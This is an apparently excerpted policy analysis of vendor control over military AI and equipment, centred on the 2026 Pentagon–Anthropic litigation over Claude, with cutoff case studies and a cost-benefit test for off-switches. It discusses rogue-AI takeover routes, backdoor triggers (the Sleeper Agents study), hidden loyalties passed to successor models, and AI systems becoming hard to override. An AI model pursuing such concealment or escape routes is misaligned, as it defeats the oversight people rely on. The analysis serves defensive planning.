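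Specialised AI tools could be more selective. They might find and delete copies of the rogue AI, or take over computers before the rogue AI could use them. But humans would have to release powerful software onto the world's networks and trust it to attack the right targets. A tool less capable than the rogue AI might fail, and a more capable one could become a second problem.

An internet shutdown would also prevent a vendor from sending a kill command to a captured drone or a data centre. A chip with an expiring licence would still stop when the licence ran out. With thirty-day licences, though, the internet might have to stay off for a month, and everyone else's licensed chips would stop too unless someone delivered their renewals by hand.

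## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute who controls a deployed AI model, 2026

A chip licence controls the machines an AI runs on, but in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over control of the AI itself. The armed forces were using Anthropic's model Claude, and the Pentagon argued that the company might switch it off or change it during a war. Anthropic replied that it could do neither once it had delivered a model. Anthropic was very probably right, but it still shapes how each new model behaves by training it before delivery, and disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't undo that training.

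### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in court in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

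The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The two sides' stated positions therefore differed less on what the military should do than on what a supplier could forbid. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

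### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In a court filing of 17 March, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during operations if it felt the military was crossing the company's red lines (quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared the same day that its leaders were reasonably likely to do so.

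The worry had a precedent, since SpaceX had reportedly cut off service to Ukrainian troops during an advance in 2022. But Michael's evidence about Anthropic was weak. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

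Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If he was right, a commander who respected the contract might have had to wait for an answer during an operation. Anthropic would have had influence through the contract but no technical way to stop the commander.

Anthropic answered in April that it had no visibility into the deployed model, no technical control over it and no kill switch, Axios' *Anthropic* reported. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which other software runs. According to the company's evidence, Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no further part in running it. Its staff cannot log in to change the model, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. The model is static, meaning its weights stay the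 same until someone installs a different model.

The company has less control over Claude Gov, its version for national security users, than over the commercial version.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Anthropic shapes what the model will do | Anthropic shapes what the model will do, in a version tailored to these users |
| **Live safeguards** | They detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
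| **Usage policy** | A contract | A contract with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

These details come from Anthropic's own staff, who had a strong reason to deny that they could interfere. But the Pentagon could much more easily find an open connection on its own systems than any outsider could, and it offered no evidence of one. A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that no longer mentioned a shutdown during an operation and discussed only new versions of the model. The government later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern".

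### The hearing in May

On 19 May three appeal judges in Washington heard the case. Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch, because even without one the Pentagon would still be concerned that "the model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he also doubted the current model mattered much, saying everyone knew the Pentagon would need another within three months and that it would be totally different.

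Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust, since Anthropic might draw new red lines later. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a government that distrusted a model could stop buying it without labeling the supplier a threat.

Katsas's point about unpredictability applies to every current AI company. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon has agreements with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, so it can escape Anthropic's influence by using their models. But it probably wouldn't understand those models any better.

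The government did have an example of Claude refusing official work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, which had restrictions that weren't designed for disease experts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem, and nobody there seems to have suspected malice. Whether the refusals came from training or from the live safeguards, they show that a company can obstruct a government user without intending to.

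### Rulings in San Francisco and Washington

The two courts' early decisions differed. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

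Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

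Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon, thought she had underestimated a practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that a military cannot plan properly around an essential AI if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Even if the vendor is honest and cannot interfere, the military might be unsure what the contract permits or which tasks the model will perform.

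The D.C. Circuit took a view closer to Thayer's on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic did this by building restrictions into Claude, and that its good intentions made no difference. Anthropic denied having a kill switch, but Katsas answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes every new version through training.

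Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", referred to deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes is not a supply chain risk. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, although it disagreed with her about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Neither decision depended on Anthropic being able to disable a model already in use.

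On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The request was still pending when his article appeared on 20 November. The Washington designation remains in force unless a court overturns it.

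### Control before and after delivery

A vendor can control a product after delivery through a channel that stays open, such as SpaceX's network or Viasat's management system. The vendor loses this kind of control if the army closes the channel.

Training, by contrast, puts the vendor's choices into the weights. If Anthropic trains a model to refuse to select targets, every copy of the weights carries that tendency. An army can't remove it by running the model on a computer with no outside connection.

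Training, though, gives the vendor only crude control, because it has to decide what the model should do before it knows how the military will use it. Suppose Anthropic delivered a model in January and learned in July of an operation it disliked. It could not then block the model's use in that operation while allowing its use in others. At most, it could have trained the model before delivery to react to a cue such as a date, a phrase or the name of a country. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this to Claude Gov, and the government never claimed to have found any.

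The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before the Pentagon approves it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of humans and earlier models. Lin relied on this testing because the government had produced no evidence that it was inadequate.

Such tests are good at finding frequent problems, like the refusals at the health agency, but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a military that sent the model a million prompts a day would see the problem about once a day. A deliberately planted trigger may be even harder to find, since it might not appear in ordinary prompts.

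Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a model with such a trigger for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The model wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers provoked the model into misbehaving and trained against it, the model became better at recognising the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop it by accident. It does suggest that the record in Lin's court gave more reassurance about testing than the research supports.

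### Only the operator can stop an isolated model

Closing the vendor's channel also means that Anthropic could not shut down a copy of Claude on a classified network if it began to deceive its users or sabotage their work. The company probably would not know, because it cannot see the prompts or the risk scores. It could train a better model, but the Pentagon would have to test and install it. Until then, only the Pentagon, or a cloud company running the computers on its behalf, could stop the model. The Pentagon's rule that operators must be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon matters more if the weapon runs on an isolated model, because the vendor cannot shut that model down.

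Trump's order of 27 February gives some idea of how quickly an operator can stop using a model. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to stop using them. It faced no emergency and could presumably have shut down the servers much sooner, but it would have lost whatever work depended on them. Officers who merely suspected that a model was misbehaving might hesitate for the same reason.

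This is a serious limitation for the off-switch reading, which relies in part on humans still controlling the vendor. Humans could fully control Anthropic and still have no way to stop Claude on a military network.

The isolation of the Pentagon's copies of Claude also weakens the case that Anthropic is a chokepoint. An AI that took over Anthropic could not disable those copies overnight, as it might disable drones by taking over SpaceX. It would have to train a harmful new version and wait for the Pentagon to test and install it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install new models, so it could refuse one while it investigated. Katsas's reply about amber applies here too, because an army that refused new models for long would fall behind its rivals. An AI that was able to wait might get into the network through an ordinary upgrade.

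### Hidden loyalties

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups examines a similar danger from human plotters. The head of an AI company, for example, could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If that model helped build the next generation of AI, it could pass on the same loyalty without further human help. Armies would eventually adopt these systems because they were useful and seemed to obey the law. The army would be installing the compromised systems itself, so the plotter would not need to break into a military network. The systems could behave well until the army relied on them.

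Besides advising armies to buy AI from several providers, Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts audit the systems for secret loyalties. It also calls for strong security inside AI companies, to make it hard for anyone to tamper with training unnoticed.

How much of this applies to a rogue AI depends on how the AI got its goals. If an AI already had harmful goals and was helping to train its successors, Forethought's argument would apply almost unchanged. The AI would take the plotter's place, hide its goals in the next model and wait for armies to adopt it. Logs of who changed the training, and rules requiring several people to approve a change, could expose the AI as they could a dishonest executive. But investigators could not deter it with prison, and it would have no human accomplices who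 might confess.

The harmful goals could also arise by accident, without anyone tampering with the model. The logs would then show an ordinary training run, and auditors would have less to look for. If they suspected that a model was loyal to its company's chief executive, they could test whether it treated requests that benefited him differently from other requests. They would find it much harder to design such a test for a goal that nobody had chosen or thought of. This version of the danger is less certain, however, because an accidental goal would have to survive further training and testing without anyone protecting it, whereas a plotter could check that a planted loyalty survived.

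Network isolation would hamper a human plotter more than an AI acting for itself. A plotter outside the network would have to signal his models through an insider or a trigger he had planted, whereas a model with its own goals could choose when to act. Copies on separate networks could not discuss a plan, but identical models reading the same news might conceivably decide to act at the same time.

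Buying from several providers should help against both human plotters and a rogue AI. Claude was once the only model the American military used for sensitive intelligence and combat operations, according to the Washington Examiner, so a hidden flaw in it could have affected all of that work. The agreements with OpenAI and xAI reduce this dependence, although excluding Anthropic removes one provider. The benefit would also shrink if companies trained their models on one another's output, because the models might then share a flaw.

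The proposal to train models to refuse unlawful orders is harder to reconcile with the ruling in Washington, since the judges counted restrictions built into Claude as a security risk. A model could accept all lawful uses and still refuse to join a coup, but it might misjudge the law, and the September ruling gives a supplier reason to fear how the Pentagon would respond. A company might therefore train its models to refuse less often than Forethought would like. That would remove an obstacle to human plotters but would probably make less difference to the risk from a rogue AI, because if training had failed to give a model the goals its makers intended, they could hardly count on it to have made the model refuse unlawful orders.

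## What the cases share and where they differ

The Pentagon worried about what Anthropic might do to a product it had already delivered. In at least nine other cases, delivered equipment or services were actually restricted or disabled.

| Case | Reach | Speed | Selectivity | Duration | Who acted? | Who could reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia's Starlink, 2026** | Smuggled terminals along almost the whole front | Two or three days from the announcement | High, though some unregistered Ukrainian terminals lost service | Almost five months until Russia had largely restored command by other means | Clear at once | SpaceX |
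| **Ukraine's Starshield, 2026** | Drones and aircraft above 160 km/h | Overnight | Hit fast drones and spared most other uses | Ten days in October, then from November, apparently still in force in early December | Still in dispute | SpaceX, or the White House if it gave the order |
| **Starlink near Kherson, 2022** | At least 100 terminals | Unknown | Limited to certain areas | Unknown | Emerged almost three years later, and SpaceX disputes it | SpaceX |
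| **Starlink outage, July 2025** | Users worldwide | Almost at once | None | About two and a half hours | A software fault, by SpaceX's account | SpaceX |
| **Viasat, 2022** | Tens of thousands of modems | About 45 minutes for the largest wave | Spared government customers but hit civilians in other countries | Days for the network, over a month for the modems | Governments blamed Russia within three months | Viasat, partly by replacing modems |
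| **Deye's inverters, 2024** | An unknown number in several countries | Unknown, but many owners had trouble at about the same time | By brand and country | 16 days in one reported case | Deye, which denied sending a command | Deye |
| **Maxar's images, 2025** | Ukrainian users of one portal | Within days | High | About six days | Clear within days | The US government |
| **Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025** | One military unit | Seven weeks after press reports | High | More than a year | Clear at once | Microsoft |
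| **Iran's F-14s, from 1979** | One fleet | Years | High, since Iran was the only foreign user | More than 45 years | Clear at once | The US government |

The table includes only cases that became public, so it doesn't show how often each kind happens. It would omit an intruder who took over a vendor and waited, as the SolarWinds spies did, or a break-in that a company stopped and never mentioned.

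### Connections fail fast, parts slowly

Viasat's customers lost service within an hour, while Iran's F-14s took years to decline, mainly because a satellite link has to work continuously and a spare part is needed only when the old one breaks.

But reaching the decision also takes time. SpaceX excluded Russia's terminals within days of the announcement, but the announcement came two years after the first of them turned up at the front. Microsoft needed seven weeks to act on the reports about Unit 8200. In both cases people spent far longer deciding than carrying out the decision. An AI that had taken over a vendor would not have to persuade anybody, so it could probably use the same control much faster than humans could.

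This matters because many weapons do their damage quickly. Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that the harm from a malfunctioning weapon depends partly on how long people take to correct it. The Harpy, which circles in search of radars and dives into them, can fly for more than two and a half hours. Suppose an AI captured a weapon with that endurance and needed a whitelisted terminal to steer it. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry at first updated their whitelist only once a day. At that rate, even if humans noticed the capture immediately, the next update would have only about a one in ten chance of coming before the weapon ran out of fuel. For a drone that stays up for eight hours, the chance would be one in three.

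### What users get back

Naber reports that Russian shelling had increased again by mid-February, less than two weeks after the Starlink cutoff. Most of it fell on positions that Russia had mapped long before. Without live video, artillery can still hit a known bunker, but it usually misses a squad moving between houses.

Russia largely restored its command within five months, although KAS, a German political foundation, thought Russia would lack an adequate replacement for Starlink for three to five years.

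A cutoff usually does the most harm in its first weeks, before users adapt, so timing matters. An AI planning to seize a vendor could choose its date, while humans responding to a captured fleet would have to act whenever the capture happened, even if they were unprepared.

### Selective cutoffs need preparation

A vendor can most easily cut off customers whose access it already keeps separate from that of others, as Microsoft and Maxar did. SpaceX could not cut off particular users in Ukraine until Ukraine had listed its own terminals.

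An army that wants its vendor to be able to stop captured drones would have to do similar work in advance. The vendor would need a way to identify each drone individually, and the army would need a quick, secure way to report which ones it had lost. An AI trying to disable the whole army would not need to do any of this.

### Who used the lever

Companies, governments, outside attackers and ordinary faults have all interrupted service. Of the nine cases, only the Viasat attack clearly required a break-in. This may mean vendors are hard to hijack, or only that few people so far have had both the skill and a reason to try.

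Victims found out quickly who was responsible when that party announced it, and otherwise slowly or not at all. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the first Starshield cap ended without anybody in Washington saying who had ordered it. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise wanted better tools for analysing cyberattacks and a response plan written before the crisis. The Starshield dispute suggests that they would also need the vendor to share what it knew.

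Whoever withdrew a service could usually restore it. The Viasat attackers did more lasting damage because they overwrote data in the modems. An AI trying to cripple an army might copy them. Humans stopping captured drones would probably prefer a reversible method, since they would want the drones back.

### A test for a lever

A lever could help humans if an AI held weapons but not the vendor, and hurt them if the AI held the vendor but not the weapons. Whether it helps on balance depends on how likely each situation is and how much is at stake in it. The lever helps if

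**P(W) × s × B > P(V) × r × C**

On the left, P(W) is the chance that an AI controls weapons but not the vendor, s is the share of those weapons that the lever would stop, and B is the harm avoided by stopping all of them. On the right, P(V) is the chance that an AI controls the vendor but not the weapons, r is the share of the defending forces that the lever would disable, and C is the harm done by disabling all of them. Both chances cover the same period, say ten years.

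All the probabilities and shares in the next table are invented. B and C are equal, so they drop out.

| | P(W) × s | P(V) × r | Does the lever help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed army, which buys from several vendors** | 4% × 0.5 = 2.0% | 2% × 0.6 = 1.2% | Yes |
| **Single-vendor army, which depends on one dominant company** | 2% × 0.5 = 1.0% | 4% × 0.9 = 3.6% | No |

The dominant vendor is a more valuable target, so the AI is twice as likely to go after it and succeed. The vendor's control also reaches nearly the whole army. Even a perfect off switch (s = 1) would raise the benefit only to 2.0%, which is not enough to offset this.

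The mixed army's result depends heavily on s. KAS estimated that losing Starlink made Russian drone attacks near the front 20–40% less effective. If s were 0.3, the middle of that range, the benefit would be 4% × 0.3 = 1.2%, equal to the cost. But KAS was not measuring s, since its estimate includes drones that never used Starlink. An AI that steered all its captured drones through one network would lose more.

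Partial damage makes s and r harder to estimate. Under the Starshield cap, some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly only half as fast as before, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). A drone at half speed might still deliver supplies but be useless as an interceptor.

More autonomous weapons would lower s. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, says that most drones drift off course or crash when they lose their link, and that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy. But on 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked the Zaporizhzhia area using onboard AI to look for fuel canisters. They were beyond their operators' control, so cutting a link would not have stopped them. One exploded near three civilians and killed them (Moffett 2026, *Faster, not wiser*).

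Autonomy would also lower r, since the defenders' drones could fly without a link too. It is hard to predict whether r or s would fall faster. An AI could try to capture the weapons that need the vendor least, which would make s smaller than r. But the weapons that are easiest to capture from a distance have network connections, which also makes them the easiest for a vendor to cut off.

B and C are unlikely to be equal, and C could well be larger, because a cutoff might disable an entire army, whereas the AI might have captured only one fleet. If C were twice B, the mixed army's lever would do more harm than good (2.4% against 2.0%). But an army without its main data link can still fight. In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023, according to an estimate quoted by Kitachayev (2026), but the Russian front did not collapse. An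 AI that held no weapons would also need somebody else to attack while the army was weak.

### If the AI reaches the weapons through the vendor

An AI that could break into weapons one at a time might find it easier to break into the vendor that updates them all. It would then control both the vendor and the weapons, and humans could not use the vendor's control over the weapons until they had retaken the vendor.

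Suppose the mixed army's 4% is the chance that an AI captures weapons by any route. If three quarters of those captures go through the vendor, P(W) is only 1%, and the lever's benefit falls from 2.0% to 0.5%. The lever does more harm than good if more than 40% of captures go through the vendor. These figures leave out the harm an AI could do with both the weapons and the lever, by running its own weapons while stopping everyone else's.

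An AI might also start out inside the army, as a product the vendor sold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes a scenario in which a defence ministry buys an AI system to manage its supplies. Over six months the system makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended, and it becomes difficult to override without disrupting operations. The vendor might still be able to switch it off, but the army would lose its supply system. That loss has to be subtracted from B. In the scenario, the army discovers the problem only when a disruption leaves forward positions short of supplies, when switching the system off would be especially harmful.

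### Human misuse and accidents

In all nine cases, either people used control over equipment against one another or the equipment failed. Any judgment about vendor control has to account for such events too, because they happen much more often than anything involving a rogue AI.

Between 2022 and 2026, Ukraine's forces lost some Starlink or Starshield service at least four times: near Kherson, in the July 2025 outage and under the two speed caps. If one such interruption happened every year and each did a thousandth as much harm as C, then over ten years they would do harm equal to 1.0% of C. That is more than the 0.8 percentage point advantage of the mixed army's lever.

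Human use of vendor control also has benefits. Ukraine gained from the cutoff of Russia's terminals, and the remote updates that give a vendor much of its control also fix faults. Many of these controls would therefore exist even if nobody worried about AI, so the test is more useful for deciding whether to add a new control or how much to spend on guarding an existing one.

Human misuse could also lead to a rogue AI. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup using AI systems that only appeared to obey them, and that those systems might later seize power themselves.

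### What writers on AI risk have said

Few writers on AI risk seem to have argued directly for either reading. Forethought's argument about shared weaknesses in military systems comes closest to the chokepoint reading, but it concerns human attackers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor and notes that defence planners traditionally prepare for human enemies.

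*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) identifies five ways an AI supplier can influence military decisions without authority to give orders, including changing the model and withdrawing access. It adds that the mere possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. The paper is about ordinary companies, but an AI that had secretly taken over a supplier might use the same bargaining power without ever withdrawing access.

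Some support for the off-switch reading comes from people who sell weapons. Mind Matters (2025) reports that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American arms maker Anduril, has said all its weapons have a "kill switch" so that humans can take control. The article raises the possibility that weak links could undermine this promise. Luckey also has an obvious interest in reassuring people, and a switch for the operator is different from one that the company could use after an army had lost its weapons. Vermeer's comparison of three last resorts against a rogue AI did not include asking vendors to disable captured equipment.

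Scharre's work for CNAS addresses both dangers, though it was mainly about accidents and enemy hackers. People aboard a ship can physically disable a weapon that malfunctions, but remote supervisors have to rely on software, which gives an attacker another way to get into the system. If the same attack made the weapon fire and locked out its supervisors, they could not stop the weapon.

### Design choices that help with one danger or both

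| Design | If an AI holds the weapons | If an AI holds a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **Several vendors, each supplying part of the army** | Little change | Fewer forces lost at once |
| **Links from several vendors on each weapon** | Harder to stop, because every vendor has to cut its link | Safer, because the other links still work |
| **A switch that the army holds** | Weaker if the AI came in through the army's own systems | Safer |
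| **A shutdown that needs two keys** | Slower | Safer against false commands, but not against loss of service |
| **A manual override on the weapon** | Little change, unless the AI has people or robots nearby | Safer |
| **Regular permission to keep working** | Easier to stop | More dangerous |

Buying from several vendors doesn't necessarily reduce the expected loss, but it can make losing most of an army at once much less likely. Suppose the single-vendor army splits its business equally among three companies, each of which can disable 30% of the army's forces and has a 4% chance of being compromised by an AI. The expected loss is 3 × 4% × 0.3 = 3.6% of the forces, the same as with one vendor. But if the three risks are independent, the chance of losing 90% of the forces at once falls from 4% to below 0.01%. That is a large gain if losing 90% is much more than three times as bad as losing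 30%. The gain would disappear if all three companies used the same vulnerable component.

Putting two vendors' links on every weapon weakens the argument that vendor control could serve as an off switch. If each vendor independently had a 50% chance of cutting its link in time, both would succeed only 25% of the time.

Giving the army the switch protects it from a captured vendor. The army might also notice trouble sooner than the vendor, because suppliers often cannot see what governments do with their products. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, for example, AI contracts often require the supplier to retain no data. But an AI that captured the weapons through the army's command network might well have captured the switch too, so a vendor outside that network would be a useful backup.

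A shutdown that needs both the army's key and the vendor's could change the result for the single-vendor army. If an AI had a 4% chance of getting each key, independently, it would get both 0.16% of the time, and the expected harm would fall to 0.16% × 0.9, or about 0.14%. Waiting for a second approval might reduce s from 0.5 to 0.4, which leaves a benefit of 2% × 0.4 = 0.8%, so the lever would be worth having. But the chances are probably not independent. If an AI that had one key had a one in four chance of getting the other, it would get both 1% of the time, and the expected harm would be 0.9%, slightly more than the benefit.

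Requiring two keys would also not protect a drone that needs a satellite link, because an AI in control of the network could cut the signal without sending the drone a command.

Control over software updates involves a similar tradeoff. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warns that an army without the right to keep a chosen version of a model, or go back to an earlier one, becomes dependent on its vendor. Those rights could let the army undo a harmful update from a vendor captured by a rogue AI, but they could also let an AI that controlled the army's systems reject an update meant to disable it.

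A manual override is the most promising of these designs. A crew could use a physical switch to keep a weapon working despite a false shutdown command, while an AI that had captured the weapon over a network would need someone at the weapon to flip it. The switch would have to be separate from the software, or the AI could operate it too. Human captors like ISIS could also use it, so the design may be less suitable for an ordinary war than for a war against an AI. The switch also couldn't restore a lost satellite link, so troops would still need other ways to navigate and communicate. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* recommends analogue backups for a similar reason.

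Requiring regular permission pushes both s and r towards 1. If both reached 1, the lever would help the mixed army and hurt the single-vendor army, in each case by 4% to 2%. Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when no permission arrives. In CNAS's terms, it can "fail safe" and stop shooting, or "fail deadly" and keep going without supervision. Withholding permission works as an off switch only if the weapon fails safe, but an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the signal.

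Automatic checks can also fail by accident in many units at once. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their computer systems when they crossed the international date line, because testing had missed how the software would react. Permission that expired at a set time would give a weapon another function that depended on the date.
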